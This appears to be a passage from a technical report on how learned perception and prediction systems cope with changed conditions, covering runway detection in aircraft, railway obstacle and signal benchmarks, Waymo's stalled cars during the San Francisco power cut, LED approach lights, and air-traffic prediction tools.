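The results of the flight tests on 31 March 2021 were more favourable, partly because the filter could also withhold guidance. At Sebastian in Florida, where Daedalean had recorded 25 training approaches to the same runway, the system began guiding the aircraft 1.9 nautical miles out on the first approach. It had no training data from Vero Beach. On one runway there, it worked on two of four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system could not settle on the target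 runway. It registered high uncertainty and gave no guidance. On the other Vero Beach runway, it worked on all three approaches despite severe glare. After sunset at Melbourne, Florida, it did not detect a runway that was in its training data, although the FAA pilots could see it. That flight was outside the stated limits, which require the sun to be above 5 degrees.

Seven approaches at one unfamiliar airport cannot support a claim about airports in general. Here, n in the 3/n rule from the first section is the number of airports, so more images of the same airports would not lower the bound. If a system worked at all 130 or so test airports of LARD 2.0, we could say with 95% confidence that it would fail at fewer than about 2.3% of similar airports.

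### An approach steeper than the stated range

London City Airport has an approach angle of 5.5 degrees instead of the usual 3 because of the buildings around it. This is steeper than LARD 2.0's limit of 5.2 degrees but well within Daedalean's range.

Whether a picture is in range also depends on where the angle is measured from, so two developers who both write "5 degrees" may mean different aircraft positions. LARD 2.0 uses a point 305 metres beyond the threshold. If an aircraft follows a 5.5-degree path that meets the runway 110 metres beyond the threshold, it is 588 metres high when it is 6 kilometres from the threshold. Its angle from LARD's point is then arctan(588/6,305), or 5.3 degrees, which is above the 5.2-degree limit. The angle drops below that limit about 3.2 kilometres out and is 4.7 degrees at 1 kilometre, so the same approach begins outside the ODD and ends inside it. Daedalean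 measures from a point 46 metres beyond the threshold, and from there the angle at 1 kilometre is 5.8 degrees.

The steep approach also makes the runway look taller in the image. Seen from 3 kilometres through LARD 2.0's camera, a runway 1,500 metres long and 30 metres wide is about 9 pixels wide on either approach, but its height is about 16 pixels on the 3-degree path and about 30 on the 5.5-degree path. At the 5.2-degree limit it would be about 28 pixels tall, so the image changes little just beyond the limit. A detector won't necessarily fail just outside the range, but its error rate there has not been measured.

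To test detection just beyond the limits, Bougacha and colleagues labelled runways outside the normal ranges but within twice the permitted values, a band that includes 5.5 degrees. A detector trained to report only runways within the ODD found 57% of the runways in this band, while one trained on both groups found 95%. Training on both lowered the mAP from 0.70 to 0.63 when detecting a runway outside the ODD counted as a false alarm. When such detections weren't penalised, the two detectors scored 0.69 and 0.70.

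These results provide little evidence about steep approaches. The team generated all aircraft positions inside the range for one target runway, so the runways in the band are probably mostly its neighbours, seen from too far to one side. A developer who wants a system to serve London City has to generate steep approaches.

The approach angle is printed on the airport's chart, so an operator can exclude a steep runway before take-off. Checking in flight that the aircraft is within the limits is harder. Daedalean's design does this using a rough position from another system, such as satellite navigation. But the landing system is partly meant as a backup for satellite navigation, so the check may be unavailable when the backup is needed.

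### Synthetic and real images

The first LARD aimed to measure how much worse a detector trained on synthetic images performs on real ones. Its 103 real images come from videos of airline landings, usually filmed from the cockpit, and show 38 runways at 36 airports. Five of these runways also appear in the synthetic training set, so a developer can compare real and synthetic images without also changing the runway.

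Ducoffe and colleagues describe this test but report no detector scores for it, and the LARD 2.0 benchmark contains only synthetic images. The test set covers only 36 airports, so by the 3/n rule, counting each airport once, even a perfect score would only show an error rate below about 8%. The videos don't include the camera's position or field of view, so they can test whether a network finds the corners but not whether the calculated position is right.

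Comparing the synthetic sources with one another gives indirect evidence. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector on each of the five sources and tested each detector on all five. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. The ArcGIS and Bing Maps detectors worked reasonably well on each other's images, since both sources lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain. The Google Earth Studio detector, trained on images that combine satellite photographs with three-dimensional buildings, generalized best to the other sources. A detector trained on all five sources had the best average score.

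Leaving out any one of the five sources lowered the overall score, so each contributed something the others lacked. Real images may contain further differences that none of the five has. The airport and aircraft position were the same in every source, so the losses come from rendering alone.

Daedalean's system was more accurate on synthetic images than on real ones. On synthetic images held back from training, the median error in the threshold distance was 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.6 pixels on real images, and 95% of errors were below 7.1 pixels, compared with 18.3. Synthetic runways are easier, probably because the images lack some of the dirt, haze and sensor noise of real pictures and because their labels are exact. Testing on synthetic images alone would have understated the median error by half, so Daedalean reports the two sets separately and does not treat the synthetic score as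 a prediction of real performance.

### Separating the runway from the look of the picture

A network that relies on the texture of X-Plane's grass will fail where the grass looks different, even if its test score is good. Valentin and colleagues examined the internals of their corner network to check how far it depends on such cues. The network divides a crop into 256 square patches and turns each into a list of 384 numbers. A small final layer then gives each patch a weight and calculates each corner's position as the weighted average of the patch centres. Because this layer is so simple, the part of the network that produces the lists must do nearly all of the runway recognition.

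The team used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, and closely reproduced each patch list by mixing at most eight of them. Together the atoms explain over 90% of the variation. The team then counted how often each atom was active in the images from each of four sources. An atom with similar rates in all four probably responds to the runway, while one active mostly in a single source probably responds to that source's visual style. The team classed the half of the atoms with the more even rates as content and the other half as style. Among the atoms the team displayed, the content atoms responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, and the style atoms to rendering flaws and ground textures.

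The final layer placed about 82% of its weight on content atoms. The network trained from random values scored 80%, which is within the margin of error, although its errors on test images were much larger. Valentin and colleagues say the score can't explain the difference between the two networks. A high content share may be necessary for a network to work at new airports, but it is evidently not sufficient.

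The same atoms can serve as a monitor during flight. Valentin and colleagues call an input "out of model scope" if the network does not detect the runway features it needs to produce its output. This differs from checking whether the aircraft is within the ODD, because an image can meet every stated limit and still lack features the network can use. The monitor treats the image as unusable by default, and each active atom from a chosen list can only raise its confidence.

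The team tested the monitor on normal crops and on crops of the same images with all four runway corners cut off. Using 34 of the 512 atoms, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it ranked a random normal crop above a random crop without the corners 96% of the time. About 78% of the chosen atoms were content atoms. If the scores for both groups followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the crops without corners would also reject about 20% of the normal ones. A system that takes six pictures a second could tolerate that if the rejected pictures were scattered, but not if they all came in the last kilometre.

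The test is also easier than recognizing an unfamiliar airport in flight, because a crop without a runway is unlike any normal input, whereas an unfamiliar airport still shows a runway, perhaps with unusual markings. The river with two bridges would be a harder and more useful case. Valentin and colleagues warn that the method will count any feature shared by all four sources, such as clear skies, as content. The same applies to features of an airport, because LARD 2.0 renders the same runways in every source. An atom that responds to one airport's terminal is therefore active equally often in all four and counts as content. The method can detect that a network depends on a simulator's style, but not that it depends on the surroundings of particular airports.

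### Recording an airport before the first landing

An operator knows long in advance which airports its aircraft will use, whereas it cannot foresee floods or dust clouds that far ahead. The main obstacle to collecting data from those airports is cost. Daedalean's staff needed about 20 seconds to label an image, so the 540 pictures of one approach took about three hours. At that rate, labelling ten approaches to each of the 980 runways in LARD 2.0 would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of one person's work, and the flights would be an additional cost. Calculating the labels from surveyed runway corners and a precise record of the aircraft's position, as the LARD software does for synthetic images, would remove most of this work.

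Airlines could also collect data on normal flights. An aircraft could carry the camera system for months without showing its output to the pilots, while software compared the system's position estimate with the one from the radio beams on every landing. A route with two landings a day would provide 60 approaches in a month, in that month's weather. The airline could then turn on guidance at each runway once the errors there had stayed within limits. This would not help at airports without radio beams or another precise reference, where pilots would benefit most from a camera-based system.

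## Train perception on new lines

A train operator knows even more about its routes than an airline does about its runways, because a train can only follow the rails. On open lines with level crossings and low platforms, though, software that replaces the driver has to find the track, read signals, notice plants growing too close, and detect obstacles such as people and fallen trees. Driverless metros mostly avoid this task because fences, tunnels and platform doors let the system assume that the track is clear, as Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*.

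A train's perception system has to find the track first, because an object is an obstacle only if it lies in the clearance gauge, the space along the track that a passing train needs. A person waiting on a platform is not an obstacle but may become one by moving two metres closer to the rails.

### A person a kilometre away

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, so it can only whistle and brake. Rail vehicles need about five times the braking distance of road vehicles, according to Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023) in *OSDaR23*, which describes a public set of railway recordings. The highest-resolution cameras in that set produce images 4,112 pixels wide. With a 30-degree lens, such a camera would have a focal length of 2,056/tan 15°, or about 7,670 pixels. A train braking at 1 metre per second squared from 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, needs 44.4²/2, or 988 metres, to stop,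 plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. At 988 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide would appear as about 13 by 4 pixels.

| Speed | Braking distance | Size of a person at that distance (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 139 m | 94 × 28 |
| 80 km/h | 247 m | 53 × 16 |
| 100 km/h | 386 m | 34 × 10 |
| 160 km/h | 988 m | 13 × 4 |

RAIL-BENCH, a set of public tests for railway perception, rates an object as easy if its box covers at least 2,500 pixels and as moderate if it covers at least 900, provided not too much of the object is hidden. With this camera, a person at the braking distance is large enough for the easy group at 60 km/h but too small for the moderate group at 80 km/h.

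A 10-degree lens would show the person at 988 metres about 40 pixels tall. But on a curve with a 1,000-metre radius, the track would leave the frame about 175 metres ahead. Tagiew and colleagues therefore recommend several narrow cameras pointing in different directions.

Train drivers usually can't see a person on the track early enough to stop from 160 km/h either. Tagiew and colleagues cite median detection distances of 240 metres for a person by day, 400 metres for a person in a safety jacket by day, and less than 60 metres for either at night. A perception system could therefore match a driver's detection distance and still not see a person in time for the train to stop.

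### Two and a half minutes in Hamburg

The German infrastructure operator DB Netz recorded the OSDaR23 dataset in Hamburg in September 2021, with cameras, lidars and a radar on a track-maintenance vehicle. The dataset contains 1,534 moments sampled at ten per second, or about two and a half minutes, in which the vehicle travelled about 426 metres. The team staged some rare events, including flames and smoke.

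All the signals are German, and the labels don't record what a signal shows or which track it applies to. The dataset has no map and no examples of damaged track or of shifted loads on passing trains. It was recorded in a single September, so it has no snow or bare trees.

The data split that Tagiew and colleagues suggest puts recordings of Altona and Rübenkamp stations in both the training and test sets. A detector could therefore score well partly because it has seen the platform before, the problem that Lilja and colleagues found in road data.

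DB InfraGO, the successor to DB Netz, has since produced a much larger set with a labelling company. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes 88 minutes of recordings with about 7 million labels. A maintenance vehicle recorded part of the set in Hamburg and Berlin, and a commuter train recorded the rest on 23 kilometres of one Hamburg line. Signals make up about 3.5% of the labels from the maintenance vehicle and 16% of those from the commuter train. The vehicles also had different cameras, so this difference may not come from the lines alone. Training a detector on one vehicle's data and testing it on the other's would measure how much performance is lost when both route and cameras change, but the paper reports no detector scores.

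### What RAIL-BENCH measures

Bätz and colleagues chose 2,500 images by hand for detecting objects and rails, and 740 for vegetation. The images come from OSDaR23, its larger successor OSDaR26, unpublished recordings by the same groups and YouTube videos. No location appears in both the training and the test images. The table gives the best results as percentages, next to those of the same network without RAIL-BENCH training:

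| Task | Trained on other images | Trained on RAIL-BENCH |
|---|---|---|
| All objects, easy | 21.6 | 39.6 |
| All objects, moderate | 14.9 | 30.4 |
| All objects, any size | 10.7 | 20.8 |
| Persons (box overlap of at least half) | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Signals (box overlap of at least half) | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Rails | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Vegetation | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| Vegetation between the rails | 43.0 | 67.6 |

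The object rows give mean average precision. The score for all objects is much lower than the score for persons because it also averages over stricter overlap thresholds and rare classes such as bicycles. The vegetation rows give the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over low plants, high plants and background.

Training on railway images improved the score for persons by almost 17 points, even though general image collections already contain many people. Bätz and colleagues attribute this gain to the different visual conditions in ordinary photographs and railway scenes.

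Rails changed least. The network in the rails row had trained on RailSem19, a public set of 8,500 images from railways and trams in 38 countries. Two other network designs scored slightly higher after training on RailSem19 alone than on RAIL-BENCH alone. Rails look much the same everywhere, so detecting them probably carries over to another country better than any other detection task on a train. RailSem19's size may also have helped, since RAIL-BENCH sets aside only 1,500 images for training.

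The score for rails also becomes less demanding with distance. One of the two measures behind it allows an error of, for example, 10% of the track's width (about 16 centimetres) or 5 pixels, whichever is larger. With the camera assumed above, 5 pixels correspond to 64 centimetres at 988 metres, where the whole track is 12 pixels wide.

A labelling rule can cause a shift. RailSem19 mostly labels plants growing on the track as track. A network trained on those labels scored 0.1% for low plants between the rails, and the same network scored 39.9% after training on RAIL-BENCH, which labels them as plants. Moving from one dataset to the other is a concept shift because the correct labels for the same image differ. The comparison uses only 65 test images, but the gap is too large for the sample size to explain.

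### Another country, another season

The only direct test in another country is very small. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), from the University of York, trained a detector on OSDaR23 and tried it on British images taken 400 metres from green signals. The detector found no signals. The paper chose that distance because British drivers should be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means 220 to 440 metres.

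The York researchers blame the low resolution of OSDaR23, which they give as no more than 1,200 lines. Tagiew and colleagues list cameras with up to 2,504 lines, so that explanation is doubtful. The test images are a more likely cause. If a camera spreads 2,048 pixels over 60 degrees, a signal head one metre tall is about 4 pixels high at 400 metres. At that size, a German signal would probably have been missed too, so the test provides no evidence about the effect of changing country.

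There are recordings of a rail line in different seasons, but no detection scores by season. Sünderhauf and colleagues published video of a 728-kilometre train journey in Norway, filmed once in each season. The video comes with the train's position but not its orientation or the camera's calibration, and researchers have used it to study place recognition. Bätz and colleagues report detection scores by class and difficulty, but not by line, country or season. The 35.1% score for signals therefore can't be used to estimate performance on a Norwegian line in January.

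Labelling is the obstacle to filling this gap. The company that worked with DB InfraGO peaked at 140,000 labels a week, and at that rate the 88 minutes would take about 50 weeks to label. The four Norwegian journeys total about 40 hours and would take 26 years to label as densely, so a developer would label only a small selection of images.

### What changes between lines

Signals differ most between countries. Two yellow lights on a German distant signal mean that the driver should expect a stop at the next main signal. In Britain, two yellow lights mean that the next signal shows a single yellow, so the stop is one signal further on. Ordinary software can handle this concept shift with a table for each country, provided the detector finds the lights. The shape and arrangement of the lights also differ, which can cause a support gap. Where a line transmits its signals to the cab by radio,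 the train does not need a camera to read them.

A perception system can correctly read a signal that applies to another track. Tagiew and colleagues note that the rules for placing signals have exceptions, and a large station may have a dozen signals side by side.

A new train type changes the camera height, which affects distance estimates, as it did between the SUV and the subcompact car. Railways can avoid this problem because the distance between the rails is constant. A standard-gauge track, with rails 1,435 millimetres apart, appears 15.7 pixels wide at 700 metres in the camera assumed above, whatever the camera's height. Software can calculate the distance from that width, with an error of about 6% for each pixel of measurement error. On Spain's broad-gauge lines, where the rails are 1,668 millimetres apart, the same software would calculate 602 metres instead of 700, and the train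 would brake too early.

Snow can cover the rails completely, but the track stays where it was, whereas drivers on a snowy road form new lanes. A train with an accurate map and position could therefore still work out where the track runs. In a tunnel, satellite positioning fails and the camera has only the train's headlights for light, so the software must estimate its position from the camera images or from wheel rotation, which is misleading when the wheels slip. Vegetation changes with the seasons and slowly over years, so a branch that was outside the clearance gauge when the developer filmed the line may be inside it two summers later.

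### A list that covers the track but not what lies on it

The York researchers argue that the fixed layout lets engineers analyse safety route by route, much as a driver has to learn a route before working on it. The operator already has drawings of the signals, curves, tunnels and platforms. It can compare them with the training data before the first run and find, for example, that the data contain no signal on a gantry over a curve. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses a model for automatic trains with fewer parts than the six-layer scheme common in road traffic, because the area near the track is easier to describe than a road scene.

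Even when the track layout is known, the software's map of it has to be accurate. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, simulated a shunting locomotive in the Munich North yard. They divided one route into short sections, each with its own narrow ODD, and placed cubes 0.5 to 3 metres wide on or beside the track. In several of the 56 runs, the locomotive stopped for a cube on the neighbouring track, because its map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points. The points are 58 metres apart on average, and on a curve with a 300-metre radius, a straight line between points that far apart deviates from the track by up to 1.4 metres.

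In the same simulation, the locomotive reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 metres but not larger ones, because the default settings for grouping lidar points kept it from recognising the larger ones as objects. All runs simulated sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., so the results don't cover the yard at night or in snow.

The operator's drawings do not list what may be on the track. Tagiew and colleagues mention bicycles hanging from the overhead wire, which no track plan would show. Objects and people are therefore as hard to anticipate as on roads, and on a railway the system has to detect them from much farther away.

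### The German specification

Germany has a published vocabulary for railway ODDs, DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN DKE SPEC 99004, 2025). It came out of safe.trAIn, a publicly funded project led by Siemens, according to VDE's press release *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025). The specification defines the ODD as the operational domain in which a given AI system, or a feature of it, is specifically designed to function, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026). Its taxonomy has three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as people and vehicles.

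The life cycle has phases numbered 0 to 10. Phase 0 covers the life cycle as a whole. The developer then describes the intended operation and its context, analyses the risks and sets the system requirements. In phase 5 the developer chooses the ODD's attributes and reduces them to a workable set. Phase 6 covers software and hardware requirements. Phase 7 covers design, including how to balance the data across the ODD, how to test, and how to monitor the system in use. The remaining phases cover validation, deployment, and operation with monitoring.

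The DIN specification excludes descriptions of individual routes, so a company that wants to move a system to another line will not find that line's ODD there. Two companies can therefore both follow the specification and have very different amounts of snow in their data. The specification also excludes safety requirements, such as those for detecting people in a danger area.

Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems* recommends keeping separate descriptions of the possible conditions, the expected conditions and those the system currently supports. For a new line, the data to collect are those for conditions that are expected but not yet supported. Fraunhofer also built a tool that compares an ODD with the labels in a data set. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, warn that if drift makes retraining necessary, the ODD itself may need a formal change, which is slow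 and expensive.

### No record from service

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that railways currently use AI only for tasks that are not critical to safety. Zeller (2025), a Siemens engineer, presented *safe.trAIn* with a chart showing automated railways, including driverless metros and Rio Tinto's ore trains in Australia. The chart labels one area, apparently driverless running on open lines, "No product available today – R&D". No operator appears to have published how a learned perception component performed after a change of line or season, so the evidence consists of data sets, simulations and the British test with no detections.

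The safe.trAIn project set a target for its perception system to fail in at most about 1% of encounters with an obstacle, which Zeller considers about as good as a driver. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent encounters without a miss would support that figure for one set of conditions. The RAIL-BENCH score for persons is not directly comparable with this target, because a train sees the same person in many successive images and needs to recognise them only once, as long as it does so early enough.

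Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, as Zeller notes, so ordinary service would take a long time to supply 300 encounters. Meanwhile, trains with drivers could carry the cameras for a full year to test how well the software finds the track and signals, since the operator's records contain the correct answers. Developers have to stage encounters with people on the track. RailGoerl24, a public set of 12,205 staged images, includes pedestrians and cyclists, but all the images come from one test centre in Görlitz, so a detector that passes there has been tested on many people against the same background.

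## Dark traffic signals, replaced runway lights and changed procedures

Even a place that developers have recorded thoroughly can change when the power fails or when others replace the lamps or change the rules. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire left about a third of San Francisco without electricity, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had driven through the same junctions for years, but dozens of them stopped there with their hazard lights flashing.

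### The power cut in San Francisco

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm its choice. The company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the agents fell behind on a "concentrated spike" of requests, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

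Waymo has not said how many cars got stuck. Its lawyer told a state hearing that the number was a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a message that Lurie, the mayor, sent to Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m., in which he wrote that one of the cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m.

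Waymo said at the City Hall hearing that about 70 agents are on duty at any time. They assist the whole fleet, which had more than 2,500 cars according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). On average, 70 agents should have been enough. The 7,000 crossings, spread evenly over five hours, would come to about 23 a minute, so 23 agents could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer.

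The wait grows quickly when requests bunch together. Suppose 300 cars are in the dark area, and each drives for two minutes between dark signals and sends a request at every one. If 50 agents each answer one request a minute, each car gets an answer every 300/50 = 6 minutes. It spends two of these minutes driving, one receiving its answer and three waiting at the junction. Doubling the number of cars to 600 triples the wait to nine minutes.

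The mobile network may have mattered as much as the number of agents, because hiring more agents would shorten a queue but would not help a car whose request never arrives. CBS News reported that the network also failed, that cars lost contact with Waymo, and that most of them then pulled over and parked. Waymo did not mention the network in its December account.

A car that crosses without requesting confirmation from a remote agent avoids both problems, and Waymo has moved toward this approach. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark signals "more decisively", and by March it said it had updated the software. The update weakens a human check, although remote agents also make mistakes, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed.

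The power cut fits only loosely into the categories of the first section. Dark signals were part of the approved conditions, and one car at one dark signal would probably have passed any test. The power cut sharply raised their share of encounters, which is a covariate shift. The weighted-average formula treats the error rate under such a condition as fixed, but here it grew with that share, because many cars needed the same call-centre agents at once. Engineers can only find this kind of error by simulating the fleet together with its call centre. Junctions where police officers directed traffic also had a concept shift, because an officer's gestures override the four-way stop.

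Nobody could have warned Waymo of the fire, but communication also failed afterwards. City officials struggled to reach the company until Lurie phoned, and Waymo apologised at the hearing for being hard to reach. Lurie did not learn that all the reported locations were clear until 8:24 p.m., more than two hours after the suspension. Cyprus Mail quotes Philip Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that regulators should now require some proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

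Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco again during the Fourth of July celebrations of 2026, a date the city and the company knew well in advance. Lurie asked California for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reported on proposed federal standards that would keep robotaxis from blocking emergency services.

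### Approach lights without heat

An enhanced flight vision system (EFVS) usually shows pilots an infrared camera's picture of the runway ahead. With it, they may continue an approach below the height at which they would otherwise have to see the runway with their own eyes. They look for cues such as the approach lights, rows of lamps that lead to the threshold. In flight tests in fog and low cloud, such a camera let pilots see the runway environment from two to three times as far away as they could with the naked eye.

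These cameras could no longer detect the lamps after the lamps changed. This problem does not depend on machine learning, since a pilot interprets the camera's picture and no component has learned from data.

An incandescent filament at about 2,900 kelvin radiates most strongly at a wavelength of 1 micrometre. Three-quarters of its energy is at longer wavelengths, which are invisible to the eye but detectable by many of these cameras. A white LED emits almost all of its light below 0.75 micrometres. The LED lamp gets warm, but a surface at 330 kelvin radiates about 6,000 times less per unit area than the filament. FAA's *EFVS Quarterly* (2022) notes that infrared sensors worked best with incandescent approach lights and that pilots may have to go around (break off the landing) if they cannot identify the required lights. The cameras depended on heat that was a by-product of lamps airports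 had installed for pilots' eyes.

FAA's *InFO 11004* (February 2011) warned operators that infrared systems do not sense LEDs, which airports were already installing under a 2007 energy law. Approach lights were then the only airport lights not yet affected, and their conversion began in early 2024. By then the agency had little choice, because manufacturers had effectively stopped making the old bulbs and the remaining stock was failing early, according to AirTAP's *Highlights from the 2025 Airport Lighting Conference in Pittsburgh*. NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, reported that the FAA tested how LEDs interact with the cameras and went ahead with the conversion.

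The FAA's *Vision 2025 (edition 2)* (2025) reports that 28 of 1,032 systems had been converted and estimates that the whole transition will take six to eight years. In February 2026 an FAA official told a standards committee that installation would resume in March at 12 to 15 systems a month, according to RTCA's *59th Meeting Minutes* (2026). At that rate the remaining 1,004 would take five and a half to seven years. For most of a decade, therefore, only some runways will have approach lights that pilots' infrared cameras can detect.

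To use the camera safely, a pilot has to know which lights the destination has. The official record is a remark in the chart supplement, the FAA's airport directory. FAA's *Vision 2024 (edition 2)* (2024) describes a planned remark that would mention LEDs at an airport without identifying the runway. The remark in FAA's *Vision 2025 (edition 1)* (2025) identifies the runway. But the remark can appear up to two months after the lamps are installed, so at 15 systems a month, as many as 30 could be missing from the supplement at once. To narrow the gap, the FAA also publishes a list of planned locations and asks pilots to report any LEDs that the supplement omits.

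Infrared emitters beside the LEDs would let the old cameras keep working, and a few airports, including Savannah and Las Vegas, have installed them on certain runways. FAA's *Vision 2026 (edition 3)* (2026) rules them out as a general solution for now. Some lamps for cold climates contain heaters to melt snow and ice, but these may not produce enough heat for a camera to detect. If a runway lamp contains an infrared element, the FAA does not test or certify it for compatibility with night vision equipment, according to FAA's *AC 150/5345-53D Addendum* (2026).

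Aircraft makers can instead install a new camera. AIN's *Universal's ClearVision Adapts to Airport Lighting Changes* (2024) reports Universal Avionics' claim that its multispectral camera, which senses wavelengths besides infrared, detects LED lights in low visibility. The camera helps only operators who buy it. The FAA also gives some operators credit for their cameras, which lets them depart for an airport where the reported visibility is worse than the approach would otherwise require. It has said that it may have to adjust this credit for infrared systems as the number of LEDs grows.

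With a pilot in the loop, the change mostly causes missed landings, because the rules require a go-around when the lights do not appear. A learned runway detector using the same camera would probably report no runway or a low score. The surrounding software would then have to treat that result as a reason to go around, even if the detector had found the same runway a month earlier.

### Learned predictions in air traffic

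Air traffic centres use learned tools to predict where aircraft will fly, which runway they will use and how long they will taxi. Controllers and schedulers plan with these predictions, but the tools do not steer aircraft. *Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, by Coupe, Amblard and colleagues, describes a NASA system that replaced one based on a hand-drawn network of gates and taxiways and on decision trees written with controllers' local knowledge. Keeping the network and trees up to date for every airport took too much work. But when a procedure changed, an engineer could edit the decision tree the same day, whereas a learned model needs records of traffic under the new procedure to learn the change.

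NASA's engineers reduced this problem by supplying current facts as inputs. The software reads the airport's broadcast of its current runway configuration and replaces the model's prediction if, for example, it is for a southbound departure while the airport is operating northbound. The engineers also separated the model's errors from errors in its inputs. In one snapshot of 96 departure-runway predictions from Dallas/Fort Worth, the model was right in 87.9% of the 66 cases in which all inputs were correct. It was right in 81.5% of the 27 cases with at least one wrong input, such as when a flight left the airport's airspace at a different point from the one predicted. The 6-point difference has a 95% margin of about ±17 points, so it could be chance.

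A closed taxiway is harder to handle because it lengthens taxi times but is not among the inputs that Coupe and colleagues describe. Engineers would notice it only through growing errors, though the system stores daily performance figures in a database, so they can look for drift over months.

The control centre at Maastricht, which manages upper airspace over parts of north-western Europe, set out to make its route-prediction tool independent of such changes. *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC’s Operational System* (Belkoura, 2021) describes the tool, a neural network that has been in use since 2018 and covers 10–15% of the traffic. The centre required that the network not depend on waypoint names, the design of military areas or agreements with neighbouring centres, so the developers gave it coordinates instead of names and drew the military areas on a grid. If the armed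 forces redraw an area, the network receives a different grid, but its inputs keep the same meaning.

Another of the centre's models predicts which sectors (blocks of airspace, each with its own controllers) a flight will skip because of controllers' working habits. These habits are not published or defined by coordinates. If a new supervisor changes one, the correct prediction for the same flight plan changes too, and the centre can learn this only by comparing predictions with the traffic. Belkoura considers wrongly predicting a skip more serious than missing one, because it makes the sector look emptier than it will be.

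The pandemic changed air traffic worldwide in 2020. *Aeolus* (2025), a collection of flight-delay data, includes an experiment that tested models on flights from September and October 2020. Models trained on July and August alone were on average 3.8 percentage points more accurate than models trained on March to August, even though the latter had four more months of data. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a random delayed flight above a random punctual one, was 0.023 higher.

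*Aeolus* attributes this to the disruption, but the experiment only partly supports that explanation. July and August are also closer to the test period in season and date, so some of the advantage might appear in an ordinary year. The experiment did not include a model trained before the pandemic, the kind an operator would have had in service in March 2020.

*Switching Scheme* (2020) trained a delay classifier on American flights from 1990 and 1991 and applied it to flights through 2008, a period that includes the attacks of 11 September 2001 and strong growth in traffic. Models that adapted during this period predicted delays clearly better than the one left unchanged. The gain was smaller than in a similar test on taxi demand, probably because delays depend less on such changes than demand does. Drift detection can trigger retraining, and *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept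 Drift* (2021) found that it worked better when its training data covered months or years, and worse when changes were very rare or very frequent.

All of these delay models were studied offline, using past records. No air traffic organisation appears to have published how the error of a learned tool in daily use grew during 2020, although a centre that monitors its tool automatically, as Maastricht does, probably has the figures.

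### A changed speed limit and the old labels

The extra months in *Aeolus* lowered accuracy by a few points. Old data do more damage when a law changes the correct answer. In 2023, Wales cut the speed limit on lit streets without signs from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Suppose a speed assistant learns limits from camera images, with 100,000 images of such streets from before the change and 5,000 from after it, and nothing in the images shows the date. A network trained on all of them learns the proportions, so it gives "30" a score of 100,000/105,000, or 95%, on every such street.

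| Training images labelled "30" | Training images labelled "20" | Score for "30" |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 95% |
| 200,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 0 | 5,000 | 0% |

Doubling the old data makes the network more confident in the wrong limit. New images correct it only when they outnumber the old ones, which could take years. Deleting the old images corrects it at once, but after a covariate shift, deleting old images would only lose information.

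Test data also go out of date. If the developer tests each release on images with 2022 labels, the corrected network is marked wrong on every unsigned lit street and the outdated one is marked right. An automatic check that blocks releases with falling scores would then keep the outdated network in the cars.

Relabelling the old images works better than deleting them when the new rule is precise. A developer who knows where each image was taken can find the unsigned lit streets in Wales and change their labels to "20" in an afternoon. Images from England keep "30", so the model needs the car's position as an input, as it does for school-bus laws that differ between states. A speed assistant that takes the default limit from a digital map needs only an updated table for that limit. It still needs a camera or a detailed map to detect signed exceptions, since Welsh councils could keep 30 mph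 on chosen streets by putting up signs.

### Who knew, and who told the maker

| Change | Who knew first | Warning before the change | How the system's maker could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut in San Francisco | The utility | None | Outage information, once the power was off |
| LED approach lights | The FAA | About 13 years in general, often none for a single runway | Notices, newsletters and committee meetings |
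| Runway direction at an airport | Its controllers | Little | Live broadcast, read by the software |
| Redrawn military area near Maastricht | The authorities responsible for the airspace | Usually some | Its developers work for the control centre |
| Speed limit in Wales | The Welsh parliament | 14 months after the vote | The published law |

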